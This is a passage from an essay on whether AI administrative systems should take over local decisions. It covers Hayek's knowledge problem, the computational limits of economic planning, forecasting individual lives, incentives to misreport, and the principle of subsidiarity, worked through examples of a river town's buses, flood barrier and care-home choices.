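Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that could keep decisions local. People may remain better than machines at reading a face or handling a rare case with little data. Messages also take time to travel. A Mars rover waits minutes for a reply from Earth, so it has to make many of its own decisions, and a drone in combat may have only milliseconds to act. People may also insist on a human judge or therapist even if a machine would do as well. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, though they think local decisions may keep an advantage in turbulent times.

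Their model also allows knowledge to move from headquarters to the managers. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on their chapter, the economist Avi Goldfarb thinks they give this too little weight. He points out that a franchise has usually already written down its local procedures in a manual. The knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains, is often at headquarters. If AI makes that knowledge transferable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and might no longer need the chain.

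In the model, this would raise α. If managers of 100 units could produce 90 per cent as much without headquarters, instead of 50 per cent, the threshold at full capacity would rise from about 1.5 to about 1.9. AI therefore changes both sides of the condition, and the model alone cannot show which change is larger. Goldfarb expects wide access to AI because personal computers, the internet and mobile phones all spread quickly as they became cheaper. But he adds that this depends on regulation and on competition among several AI models, and that dangerous uses would spread too.

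A well-equipped council in the river town could model floods as well as a national agency could. This would reduce the agency's advantage in knowledge, but the town's barrier would still send water downstream. That spillover would then be the agency's best reason for making the decision. For a decision with little spillover, such as how late the library should stay open, the agency might have no reason to be involved.

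### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Several writers who doubt that AI could replace markets rely heavily on the discovery argument. In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Zou (2025) accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, but argues that prediction is not discovery and that a simulated price differs from one formed when people risk their own property and make profits or losses. In his view, planning by firms and governments works best inside a competitive market with many decision-making centres.

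Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, goes further and denies that AI makes central planning workable for a nation or even for a firm. He borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling. Most people would have no idea what they would pay for a can of sparkling water if asked without any context. They find out when they are at an airport with a free drinking fountain nearby, or have just walked five miles in the sun.

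A planner could reply that it does not need to know what one thirsty walker would pay, because weather reports and past sales give a good estimate of how many cans of water a café will need. Davidson accepts that AI can make such forecasts. But the past sales exist only because people were free to buy or refuse. If the planner began handing out the water, its records would gradually become records of its own decisions. The same problem arises for any system that learns from people's choices and then makes those choices for them. A system that leaves most choices to people avoids it.

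Davidson applies a similar argument to large firms, which plan on a huge scale without collapsing. He follows the economist Murray Rothbard in arguing that they succeed because they can check their internal costs against prices in outside markets, and that a single firm owning everything would have no outside prices to use. This is Mises's argument again, and it seems right about a firm that size. One of Davidson's cases fits it less well. In the early 1920s, General Motors was centralising its decisions, but a slump in 1924 revealed that it had no reliable figures for sales of its own cars. The company fixed this by getting reports from dealers and buying data on new registrations. Its problem was transmitting information, which AI is good at.

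His evidence about AI itself has also aged. Davidson relied on 2023 research to argue that AI can only draw on the past, because it is trained on existing data. But an AI that acts can produce new data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention an experiment in which one of Anthropic's models made all the key decisions for a small online shop. It failed to make a profit and made some comically bad choices, but each sale or refusal gave it information that was not in its training data.

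An essay from Cosmos Institute imagines a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan, but who could not list the signs she is responding to. The essay grants that an AI might learn to detect the same signs, perhaps even from its own dealings with customers. But it argues that the AI would still judge everything by a measure that someone had given it, and so would not notice when the measure had stopped fitting the situation. The bank manager would notice, because she has to live with her customers, her employer and her reputation all at once.

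This shows less than the essay claims. A capable system could report that its measure seems wrong and ask for a new one, and bank managers miss changes too. The essay's other main example supports a better argument. In 1979 Akio Morita, a founder of Sony, launched the Walkman although the rest of the company objected and surveys showed no demand for a tape player that could not record. He had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach, which an AI could have noticed too. Morita's guess became knowledge because he was free to act on it when nearly everyone around him disagreed, and because customers could then show who was right. So the discovery argument is mainly a case for letting many people try things independently, and it holds whether or not people perceive more than machines do.

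### Needs, quarrels and public priorities

A town system would mostly deal with matters that have no market. Hayek thought his problem arises in nearly all social life, including language and cultural inheritance. The transmission argument applies here too, since the night worker's tiredness is as local a fact as an idle machine. The discovery argument applies less evenly, because it combines two claims. One is that people learn what they want by choosing. The other is that competition picks out the better attempts, which other people then copy.

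Some needs don't depend on what anyone chooses. A blood test can show that a patient needs insulin, and a system with the result may have information that the patient lacks. But how a person wants to live can depend on what he tries and chooses. The daughter's father may not know whether he could be happy in a care home until he has spent a week there, and his opinion may change again once he has made a friend. He finds this out by trying, without any prices or competition. A central system could arrange the week, but a prediction could not replace it if part of what he needs is to make up his own mind.

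In the quarrel, what each neighbour would accept depends on what the other offers and how. The night worker might say in a survey that any drumming before four o'clock is intolerable, then agree to three o'clock after an apology. A very good system might have predicted three o'clock, but neither neighbour would have promised anything until they had both agreed, and a settlement they have to keep every afternoon depends on those promises. Competition plays almost no part here, because nobody can run rival versions of the quarrel to see which ends best, and another pair's settlement may not suit these two.

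Public priorities are the hardest case, because formal planning tends to start after someone has chosen them. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* describes planners who want a certain bundle of goods, and sets aside how they arrived at it. Mises likewise treated the choice between wine and oil as a simple matter of will. But choosing priorities is much of the town council's work. Some residents will have no view on whether a flood meadow is worth losing a football pitch until they have heard the arguments, and others will change their minds.

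So people do discover their priorities by taking part in decisions, but politics is worse than a market at weeding out mistakes. A shop that nobody likes will close, but a council that has spent its money on the wrong thing may never find out, because residents cannot see how the alternative would have turned out. That is a reason to consider advice from a system that has analyzed a hundred other towns. It is also a reason to let towns make different choices, since comparing towns that all did the same thing would reveal little.

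### Could the system run experiments?

A system could answer much of the discovery argument by running experiments. To learn whether people want a night bus, it could run one for six weeks and count the passengers, or try different routes in different districts. Trials work well when they are cheap, easy to reverse and quick to show results. They would not work for the flood barrier, which the town can build only once and which might not face a serious flood for twenty years.

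Running a trial also differs from leaving people free to try things. A system with a limited budget will test the ideas it rates most promising, so it would probably have turned down the Walkman. The town could correct for this by reserving some of the budget for residents' proposals that the system rates poorly. The system also needs a measure of success, whereas a shop's customers decide whether it succeeds by buying or leaving. If the system only counted passengers on the night bus, it would miss that the town had funded the bus by cutting the morning service, and that a pensioner had stopped going out as a result.

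A trial also has to let people refuse to take part, or it won't reveal what they want. If residents had to use the service the system gave them, high usage would show only that they obeyed. People asked directly what they want may not answer honestly if they know their answers will affect what they get.

Independent choices can also become alike without any central authority. Acemoglu worries that a large share of humanity may get its information from the same AI model. If everyone in the valley asks the same adviser whether to open a café, and it advises against it, the valley may have no new cafés. A society could then try fewer things than before, even though people are still free to experiment.

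An AI administrative system can therefore replace part of the discovery that people do for themselves, but it still needs them to suggest ideas it would reject, turn down what it offers and judge the results. This might take little more than a suggestion box and a fair count for the night bus. In the care home, the father and his daughter would decide whether the trial week went well.

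## What would more computing power solve, and what would it leave?

In the 1960s, Lange believed that a computer could do a planning board's sums in less than a second. Computers have become much faster since then, but every system still has bounded computation, meaning a finite capacity to gather, process and act on information in the time available. Some objections to an AI administrative system weaken as that capacity grows, while others would apply to a machine of any speed.

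### The size of the planning sum

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich stated the planner's problem as a linear program. The planner gives each product a weight, then looks for the quantities that give the highest weighted total within the limits of the available materials, labour and machine time. Every relation has to be linear, so making twice as many nappies takes exactly twice as much cloth.

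*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012) estimates how long a computer would take to plan a whole economy. The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Commercial software could handle that many unknowns in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously allowed it one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to count each product separately in each place. A thousand places would give 12 billion unknowns. With the best methods he knew of, the number of steps grew roughly as the 3.5th power of the number of unknowns, so a problem 1,000 times larger would take 1,000^3.5, or about 32 billion, seconds instead of one, which is about a thousand years.

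Settling for a rough plan would barely help, because these methods take almost as long to calculate a rough plan as an accurate one. Calculating only the right prices and letting people trade at them wouldn't help either, because as far as anyone knew, that was as hard as calculating the plan.

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell argue that estimates like this leave out the structure of the problem. A shirt needs cloth, thread and buttons but no cement, so a table showing which products go into which others consists mostly of zeros. Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* (1990) describes a program that stores only the nonzero entries. It starts with the existing stocks and a target for every product, finds the input limiting each industry, and keeps moving spare stocks to the industries furthest below target.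 Cockshott estimated that planning for a million products would take 10 to 100 billion steps, which a laptop can now do in about a minute.

*Critique of Engelhardt on planning* (Cottrell, 2021) makes a similar argument against another estimate, that dividing 80,000 goods among 6 billion consumers would take 10^19 years. The estimate assumed a general method whose computing time rises with the cube of the problem's size. Cottrell wrote a method for this problem whose computing time rises only in proportion to its size, and calculated that a supercomputer would need about five minutes. He also called it absurd to suppose that planners could know how much every consumer values every good, as the problem requires.

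In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi wrote that Cockshott's work only adds up the resources a plan needs, without choosing the plan. This is slightly unfair to the 1990 program, which also divides scarce stocks among industries. But the program takes the targets as given and allows only one way of making each product, so it cannot be used to choose between cotton and polyester for shirts, a choice that depends on who else needs the cotton.

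Since then, software has made progress on the full problem. *PDLP* (2025) describes a method that starts from a rough answer and improves it over many rounds that each take little computation, and tests it on eleven very large problems that traditional software struggles with. *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck, 2026) reports using a method of the same family on 76 graphics processors to solve, in 32 minutes, a problem with 13.6 billion unknowns, slightly more than Shalizi's 12 billion.

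The comparison makes planning look easier than it is, because Deza and colleagues invented a delivery problem with only 34 commodities and about 2 million constraints. A Soviet plan would need at least one constraint for each product in each place, or 12 billion in total. The number of unknowns is also a poor guide to difficulty. The delivery problem took 4,600 rounds, while a problem about locating sources of heat, with only 32 million unknowns, took 935,040 rounds and eight hours on slower hardware. A harder version of the heat problem remains unsolved. So nobody has shown that software could plan a whole economy, but it is no longer reasonable to estimate that doing so would take a thousand years.

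Shalizi himself called the difficulties of planning "about scale, not principle" and accepted that planning works for problems of limited scope. Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, found it trivial to plan for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods on ordinary hardware, which is a far larger problem than planning a town's bus service.

Some small problems are still hard because they involve all-or-nothing choices. Shalizi's example is a regular flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which has a fixed cost however few people fly. A town also has to either run a bus route or not. With 40 possible routes there are about a trillion combinations, and each additional route doubles the number. Good software can often rule out most of them quickly, but no known method is fast in every case. More computing power helps, but a machine a thousand times faster could check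 every combination for only ten more routes in the same time.

An optimal plan can be a bad one because it leaves no room for error. *Input-output analysis with a sphere packing approach* (2026) explains that the best answer to a linear program lies at a corner, where several constraints are at their limits. A small deviation in the wrong direction breaks the plan, and in practice people never carry out a plan exactly. The planner can choose a slightly worse plan with some slack, but must know how wrong the data might be to judge how much slack to leave.

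### How much attention could each person get?

An administrative system also has to read letters, listen to people and consider their cases. Language models process text in tokens (words or parts of words), and providers' token counts show roughly how much capacity is available for this work.

Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that the models Google offers to outside developers process about 22 billion tokens a minute. Divided equally among the world's 8.3 billion people, that is about 3,800 tokens each a day, or nearly 3,000 words. Across all its products, Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. That is about 13,000 tokens per person a day, or just under 10,000 words.

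The daily ration of 10,000 words is about an hour of speech, but it would not cover an hour of conversation with a chatbot, which generally processes the whole conversation again before each reply. If each exchange adds 200 tokens and all this rereading counts toward the ration, it runs out after about eleven exchanges. The father's medical file might be 20,000 words long, so reading it once would use two days' ration. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* points out that token counts mostly measure computing effort rather than use or practical value. One person might get more from 500 well-chosen words than another gets from 10,000.

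This limit is easing quickly. Google processed 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month in late 2025, according to its *Q3 earnings call*, more than double its total about seven months earlier. Use by outside developers rose from 16 to 22 billion tokens a minute in one quarter, and at that pace it would grow more than tenfold in two years. Google is only one provider. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, this growth lets headquarters process more units, which weakens one reason for leaving decisions to local managers.

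But capacity still has other uses. Pichai said Google was short of supply, and that nearly 500 of its cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in a year, at least as much as 200,000 people would get from the larger ration. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, ask whether a superintelligent agent with the task of advancing human knowledge should also regulate every home thermostat. Even if it could do so better than anything else, it would have to give up some research, and a cheap device already keeps a room at 20 degrees.

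Opportunity cost is a reason to give small jobs to something cheaper, but it does not determine who should have authority over them. For example, a central system could choose the temperature for every home in the valley and leave the switching to the thermostats. Whether a household should set its own temperature does not depend on the price of computing.

People's time is also scarce. *Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between where information is and where the computing happens. In an election, for example, one commission counts the votes, but each voter has to supply one. If the river town has 5,000 residents and each spends ten minutes a week answering the system's questions, together they spend over 800 hours, as much as 20 full-time jobs. With more computing power, the system can choose better questions, but people still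 need time to answer them.

Communication can slow a computation even inside a computer centre. Deza and colleagues found that 4,000 rounds on a shipping problem took 107 seconds on one processor and 113 seconds on four, because the four had to keep exchanging results.

### What Ashby's law proves

Some writers think a central authority can never have enough capacity, because a society is more complex than whatever governs it. They often cite the law of requisite variety, which the psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. The law is about a regulator that tries to keep some result steady despite disturbances. Suppose there are D possible disturbances, the regulator has R possible responses, and two different disturbances never lead to the same result when the regulator responds to both in the same way. Then the number of different results is at least D/R, however well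 the regulator chooses its responses.

A regulator with R responses to D disturbances must use at least one response for D/R or more of them. The proof assumes that disturbances met with the same response lead to different results, so there must be at least D/R different results. If 12 kinds of trouble can hit the morning buses and the depot has four backup plans, there will be at least three different results. To get the same result every morning, the depot needs at least 12 plans.

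The law therefore rules out full control by a regulator with too few responses, such as a ministry that can only issue one timetable for the whole country. But it does not show that central government must fail, and its assumption often does not hold. A bus shelter, for example, is a single response that protects people from rain, hail and snow. A town also rarely needs one exact result, because passengers may not care whether a bus is one minute late or two.

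The law of requisite variety also doesn't depend on where the responses come from. A central system that can write a different letter to each of a million people may have as much variety as a million separate officials, and a town council with three options is as limited as a ministry with three. AI makes varied responses easy to produce, so it weakens this argument for local control in the same way that tailoring weakens Oates's. But a regulator with enough responses still has to know which disturbance it faces and which result people want.

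Shalizi invokes the law to argue that a dictator, being only one human, cannot have real preferences about every good in an economy. An AI system could produce a weight for each of 12 billion items, but someone would still have to decide whether those weights were right, and nobody could read them all.

### Forecasting one person's life

To tailor decisions to individuals, a system often has to predict what will happen to them. The best-known test of such predictions is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and more than a hundred colleagues published in 2020. It used an American study that had followed several thousand children since their birth around 2000. The organisers gave researchers nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected up to the time the child was nine. The researchers had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including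 the child's school grades, household hardship and eviction. The organisers showed them the true outcomes for half the families and scored their predictions on families whose outcomes they had not seen.

A score of 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 means perfect prediction. The best entries from the 160 teams scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model using four pieces of information chosen by an expert did almost as well.

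These scores are even weaker than they look, because the typical error is proportional to the square root of one minus the score. A score of 0.2 means an error only 11 per cent smaller than the error from guessing the average. Halving that error would take a score of 0.75.

The challenge is limited as evidence about today's systems, because the teams used the methods of their time and had outcomes for only about 2,000 families to learn from. In 2023, Germans Savcisens and colleagues published life2vec, a model trained on Danish registers that cover the jobs, incomes, diagnoses and addresses of about six million people. In one test, the model predicted which members of a group aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. Half of them did, and the model was right about 78 per cent of the time, considerably better than earlier methods.

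Even a model that is right 78 per cent of the time would be a weak basis for decisions about individuals. Suppose it predicts who in the town will die within four years, and is equally accurate for those who die and those who survive. If 20 in every 1,000 people die, it would flag about 16 of them, but also about 216 of the 980 survivors, so only about one in fifteen of the people it flagged would die. This might be good enough for offering a free health check, but not for refusing someone a place in a training course.

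Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the same American study to learn why forecasts had missed, and published their analysis in 2024. They separated two sources of error. One is a failure to learn the patterns in the data, which more examples and more computing power can reduce. The other would remain even with a perfect model of the recorded information, because the outcome also depends on things that nobody recorded or that had not happened yet. Better records can capture more of what went unrecorded, but they reduce privacy. Even a complete record of the daughter's father's life up to today might not reveal that he will break his hip next March on a loose stair rod.

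Totals are often much easier to forecast than individual lives. Suppose 400 people in the town each have a 5 per cent chance of needing a care home next year, independently of one another. The system may be unable to predict which of them will need a place, but it can forecast that about 20 will, give or take 4. For a region with 40,000 such people, it can forecast 2,000, give or take 44. It can therefore plan the number of beds well, and covering a larger area reduces the margin of error relative to the total. An epidemic or a heatwave would make this calculation unreliable, because the individual risks would then rise together.

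### Why people might misreport

Unlike stars and raindrops, people change their behaviour to influence a forecaster. Shalizi thought there was no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to planners about their resources and abilities. AI can catch some of these lies. For example, a system with access to delivery records and electricity meters may detect that a factory is hiding a machine. People's claims about what they want are harder to check, because there may be no record to compare them with.

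Fernández Salguero (2026) describes a simulation in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* in which a computer planner easily beat a market, with an average loss of about 0.10 compared with 0.31. He warns that the design favoured the planner. For instance, the planner used the table of which industries supply which others, while the firms in the market did not, and about 40 per cent of sectors in a typical simulated world had no firm. People who exaggerated their needs in the simulation ended up worse off, but it included only one kind of exaggeration and a penalty chosen to deter it, so this result does not show that people would report honestly in general.

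Economists have found rules under which each person does best by being honest. One is the pivot rule, which Edward Clarke published in 1971. Suppose three households in the river town are considering a footbridge that would cost them 30 each. The bridge is worth 70 to the first household, 20 to the second and 5 to the third. The total value of 95 exceeds the total cost of 90, so the town should build it. But if the town just asked for the values and added them up, the first household would have a reason to claim 200 and the third to claim 0.

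Under the pivot rule, a household pays a tax only if its report changes the decision, and the tax equals the net loss that the change causes other households.

| Household | Value of bridge | Share of cost | Net gain | Net gain of the other two | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 30 | 40 | −35 | 35 |
| Second | 20 | 30 | −10 | 15 | 0 |
| Third | 5 | 30 | −25 | 30 | 0 |

Without the first household, the other two would reject the bridge, which costs them a net 35. The first household therefore pays a tax of 35 and is still better off by 5. It cannot reduce the tax by claiming a lower value, because the tax depends only on what the others report. If it claims too little, it loses the bridge. The other two cannot gain by lying either. To stop the bridge, the third household would have to exaggerate its loss and pay a tax of 30, which is more than the 25 the bridge costs it.

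If the town shares the 35 in tax equally among the three households, each gets about 11.67. But the third household can then gain by claiming that the bridge is worth 1 to it instead of 5. The town still builds the bridge, the first household's tax rises to 39, and the third household's share rises to 13. To keep everyone honest, the town has to spend the money on someone outside the three households. The households gain 5 in total from the bridge but lose 35 in tax, so together they end up 30 worse off than if nobody had proposed the bridge.

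In the 1970s, the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that no rule for group decisions can always make honesty each person's best policy, pick the option with the highest total value and balance the payments. Bargaining has a similar problem when each side knows something the other does not. Both problems arise because people can have reason to misreport what they know or want, so a faster computer does not solve them.

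The pivot rule also fails when people collude. If the first household claims 170 and the second claims 120, neither claim changes the decision alone, so neither household pays any tax. The first household gains 40 instead of 5 and can pay the second 20 for its help. In a large town, one person's report will rarely change a decision, so the taxes are usually small, but people also have little reason to work out what a project is worth to them. The rule also measures value by what people would pay, so it gives more weight to those with more money.

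### How people respond to targets, policies and forecasts

People can also undermine a system without lying to it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the town's system rewards bus drivers for punctuality because punctual routes have had happy passengers in the past. Drivers who are running late may start skipping stops, which would make the buses more punctual but the passengers less happy.

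A more capable system can track many measures at once, read every complaint and notice when buses skip stops. But people can use more computing power too. If the system allocates flats based on written applications, applicants will have an AI write whatever scores best. Extra computing power on both sides may leave the system no better informed than before.

The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument in 1976. People choose what to do partly in response to current policy, so patterns from the past may not last when the policy changes. Suppose the river floods once every 20 years, and only 20 houses stand on the low ground because people know the risk. On average, one house floods each year. The town then builds a barrier that lets the water through only once every 100 years. The system uses the old housing records to predict the average will fall to one house every five years. But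 people now feel safe and build another 180 houses there, so the average rises to two houses a year.

Lucas wanted economists to model the reasons for people's choices, because those reasons are less likely to change when the policy does. A good AI system could do this and predict the new houses. More computing power would help it consider more of the ways people might react, but the records would contain little direct evidence about a policy the town had never tried.

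Even a forecast can change what it predicts. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction in 2020. Suppose 80 people would take the eight o'clock bus if they expected it to be empty, and one of them stays away for every two passengers the system forecasts. If the system forecasts 80 passengers, 40 turn up. If it forecasts 40 the next day, 60 turn up. If each day's turnout becomes the next day's forecast, the forecasts then go to 60, 50 and 55, and settle at about 53, where the forecast is right.

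If people react more strongly, the forecasts may never settle. Suppose that 150 people would take a bus that was forecast to be empty, and that three of them stay away for every two passengers in the forecast. A forecast of 60 would be correct. But if the system starts at 50 and then always forecasts the previous day's passenger count, its forecasts go to 75, then about 38, then about 94, moving further from 60 each time. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated updating does settle if people react weakly enough. A system that knew exactly how people react could calculate the answer and publish 60 on the first day. To learn how people react, it needs evidence of their reactions more than it needs computing speed.

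A forecast can also come true because the system acted on it. If the system predicts that the father will soon need a care home, it might give his hours of home help to someone else. Without that help he declines and moves into a care home, and the forecast counts as a success. To learn whether he could have stayed in his own house, the system would have had to keep providing the help.

### A thousand times more computing power

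Suppose the river town's system became a thousand times faster. It could test far more bus timetables, and it could read everybody's letters in full. Any rule that kept it from a task only because it lacked capacity would be out of date. Its forecasts of people's lives would improve only where the data already contained patterns it had failed to learn.

More computing power would not remove the third household's reason to understate the value of the footbridge, or produce a refund that kept everyone honest. Better evidence about how people react would make forecasts and policies more reliable, but the system could get that evidence only by observing choices that people were still free to make. Limits on computing power are therefore a temporary reason to keep a mandate narrow, while people's incentives, their limited time, and events that are unrecorded or have not happened yet are lasting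 reasons.

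## What does the principle of subsidiarity require?

Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher body should act only where lower ones cannot do so adequately, and should then support them rather than absorb them. Versions of it appear in Catholic teaching, federal constitutions and European Union law. *Subsidiarity* (Follesdal, 2025) describes it as a rebuttable presumption in favour of the more local body, so people who want to move a decision upward have to justify the move. Anyone proposing to give an AI administrative system a new task would therefore have to show why the people who now do it should stop.

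### From Althusius to the European treaties

The Calvinist jurist Johannes Althusius published an early version of the principle in 1603. *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle* (Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli, 2015) explains that he saw communities as supports, in Latin *subsidia*, for the needs of individuals. In his account, communities created political authority by agreement with one another, and the central state could take on only what all of them judged to be in their interest.

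Pope Pius XI gave the best-known statement of the principle in *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), an encyclical (a letter of papal teaching). He complained that the associations that once stood between individuals and the state had nearly all collapsed, and that the state had taken over their work and been crushed by "almost infinite tasks and duties". He called it an injustice to give a larger association what smaller ones can do, because social activity should help the members of society and "never destroy and absorb them". But he accepted that the division of work can change with conditions, and that only large associations could now do many things that small ones used to do.

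Pius XI also described how a state can absorb an association without abolishing it. In a recently introduced system, evidently fascist Italy's, the state gave one recognised syndicate in each trade the sole right to make labour agreements, and it banned strikes. He saw some advantages in this but reported a fear that the state was replacing free activity when it should only assist it. A town council could be in a similar position if it still met every month but an AI system had already settled everything on the agenda.

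Pius XI had two reasons for leaving work to smaller bodies. One was that lesser matters distract the state from what only it can do. This reason weakens as computing power grows. The other was that taking work away from people who can do it wrongs them, and this applies equally to an AI system with capacity to spare.

Subsidiarity has been part of EU law since the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. The current version, Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, applies wherever the Union does not have exclusive power. A proposal for Union action must pass two tests. Under the sufficiency test, the member states must be unable to achieve the aim sufficiently at national, regional or local level. Under the comparison test, the Union must be able to achieve it better "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action". The Union must give its reasons publicly and may act only "in so far as"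 the tests are met, so it can take on part of a matter and leave the rest to the member states.

The newest papal statement, the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, May 2026), is about AI. It lists subsidiarity among the main principles of Catholic social teaching, alongside solidarity, social justice and the common good. It opens with two building projects from the Bible. The people who built the Tower of Babel had "a single language, a single technology, a single direction", and ended up scattered. Leo writes that Nehemiah "did not impose solutions from above" when he rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem. He gave each family a section to repair, listened to their concerns and coordinated the work.

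The wall is a good example because it could not have been left entirely to the families. Someone had to make sure that the sections met, since a gap would have left the whole city exposed. Leo also points out that the main developers of new technology are now private companies, often with more resources than many governments. Pius XI was mostly worried about the state, but the higher body that takes over a town's work could now be the company that supplies its software.

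### Leaving alone and helping

Subsidiarity requires a government to help lower bodies and not to absorb them, and a government can fulfil one of these duties while neglecting the other. A ministry that makes towns responsible for flood defence but gives them no money has not absorbed their role, but it has not helped them either. If the ministry instead builds every barrier itself, it helps the towns stay dry but absorbs their role by making all the decisions.

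The duty to help is much older than the European versions of subsidiarity. According to Follesdal, the Confucian philosopher Mencius held in the fourth century BC that responsibility for people who could not look after themselves fell first to the family, then to the community, and then to the ruler. The ruler had to keep granaries as a last resort, avoid taxing people so heavily that they could no longer meet their own duties, and help those who could not support themselves become able to do so. Follesdal finds a similar idea in an Islamic tradition in which the Prophet Muhammad helps a beggar earn his own living, because giving money was appropriate only for people who could not work.

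These duties matter for an AI administrative system because it can help without having authority. In *Subsidiarity as a Normative Political Concept*, Da Silva and Weinstock define the authority that should stay close to the people affected as final, meaning that no other body can substitute its own decision. By that definition, the river town's council can take any amount of advice from the system and still hold authority. It loses that authority if the system can overrule it, and perhaps, in practice, if its members stop reading what they approve.

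### Is local control a means or an end?

Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli sort the traditions of subsidiarity into those based on liberty, efficiency and justice. On the efficiency reading, the lowest level that can do a job effectively should do it. Economists who study federal systems reason like this when they match each public service to the population that benefits from it. Local bodies have no veto, because a town that enjoys a shared service without paying its share could otherwise block it. On this reading, local control is a means to better services, so there is no reason to keep it once something else works better.

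On the self-determination reading, governing one's own affairs is valuable in itself, even if someone else would do it better. Some American opponents of a strong federal government also believed that taking part in local politics made people better citizens. An essay from E-International Relations combines both readings. It argues that smaller units should have power as far as possible, so that they can develop and use their capacity for self-determination, but accepts efficiency as a reason for moving power elsewhere.

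For most of the history of subsidiarity, the two readings led to similar conclusions. Distant officials knew little about local conditions, so leaving decisions to a town was usually both more efficient and more respectful. A very capable AI would make the two readings lead to different conclusions, because it could know enough about local conditions to decide more efficiently than the town, even where leaving the decision to the town would be more respectful.

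### If the AI does everything better

Suppose the system would write a better timetable than the council, propose a fairer settlement than the neighbours and choose a more suitable care home than the daughter. On the efficiency reading, it should then decide all three matters, except where moving the decision would do more harm than good. The two-town calculation about mosquito spraying likewise showed that a system that makes small enough errors does better than local choice wherever there is a spillover.

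Article 5(3) would protect the town better. If the council's timetable gets people to work on time, the town achieves its aim sufficiently, even if the system's version would save each passenger four minutes. The comparison test also helps, because the higher body's advantage has to come from the scale or effects of the action. On the plain wording, the Union would not be entitled to act just because officials in Brussels were cleverer than officials in Dublin, and by the same test an AI would not be entitled to act just because it was cleverer than the council.

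But efficiency alone gives the town no reason to settle for a sufficient timetable when it could have a better one. What counts as sufficient may also change. If other towns let the system run their buses and waiting times there fall from 12 minutes to 5, passengers in the river town may soon find 12 minutes intolerable. The sufficiency test therefore protects local bodies reliably only if people have some other reason to value local decisions. The self-determination reading gives them one, and how much weight it deserves is part of the larger question of whether self-government is worth keeping.

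The duty to help also limits the system's authority by changing what the tests should compare. They should compare the system in charge with the council acting with the system's help, rather than with the council working alone, as is usual. Suppose the council working alone would save passengers no time, and the system in charge would save each of them 10 minutes a day. With the system's advice, the council adopts a timetable that saves 8 minutes rather than 10, because it insists on keeping a slow stop outside the church. Giving the system authority would then save only 2 more minutes, and even that may not be an improvement if the residents would rather have the stop.

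A system that can do a job well can usually help others do it, so a more capable system also lets the council do more. Its ability is therefore a weaker argument for giving it authority than it first appears. Help works less well when there is no time to consult anyone, or when the council ignores good advice and people get hurt.

Help from a higher body also cannot remove a conflict of interest like the one over the flood barrier, so in such cases the higher body needs authority as well as knowledge.

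Subsidiarity needs some adapting before it fits an AI. The principle was designed for bodies ranked by size and closeness to the people affected, and an AI has no fixed place in that ranking because the same software can serve a household or a continent. If the river town's council hands the timetable to a system it controls, the decision stays in the town, so a rule about levels of government, like Article 5(3), does not restrict the handover. The wording in Pius XI's encyclical is broader, since he wanted individuals to keep what they can do "by their own initiative and industry".

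It is also unclear whether a town may willingly hand over its work. Althusius held that authority came from agreement, so on his view a willing handover would probably be legitimate if every community involved saw a benefit. Pius XI condemned assigning work to a larger body as well as taking it, which might count against even a willing handover. A sensible compromise is to let the town delegate writing its timetable on terms that allow it to take the job back. To do that, the town needs someone on the council who still knows how to write a timetable.

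### Project Cybersyn and the time limit

None of these texts explains how to find out that a lower body cannot manage. Project Cybersyn, which Chile worked on from 1971 to 1973, included a procedure for this. President Salvador Allende's government was nationalising much of the country's industry and hired Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, to help run it. Under his design, factories sent production figures to Santiago by telex, and a computer there checked whether each figure was normal.

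If a figure looked wrong, the factory was warned first. Its managers had a set time to fix the problem, and higher officials were not supposed to intervene in the meantime. If the problem remained after that time, the warning went to the committee responsible for that industry. It went to the top only if the committee also ran out of time with the problem unsolved.

This procedure puts the sufficiency test into practice by giving the lower body a chance to succeed. A capable AI might immediately predict that the factory would fail, and take over on that basis. It might often be right, but the managers would never learn to fix the problem, and nobody would discover when the prediction was wrong. A time limit prevents this but delays intervention. A month's delay might be acceptable for a late bus, but the limit for a leaking gas main would have to be close to zero. Whoever sets the limits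 has considerable power, because very short ones would send almost everything to the centre.

Chile's experience does not show whether the procedure works. The telex network helped the government direct scarce lorries during a truck owners' strike in October 1972. But the rest of the project was only partly in use when a military coup ended it in September 1973, so the time limits were never tested for long. They also depended on ministers' restraint, because the computer in Santiago had the figures from the start and a minister could have asked for them before a limit expired.

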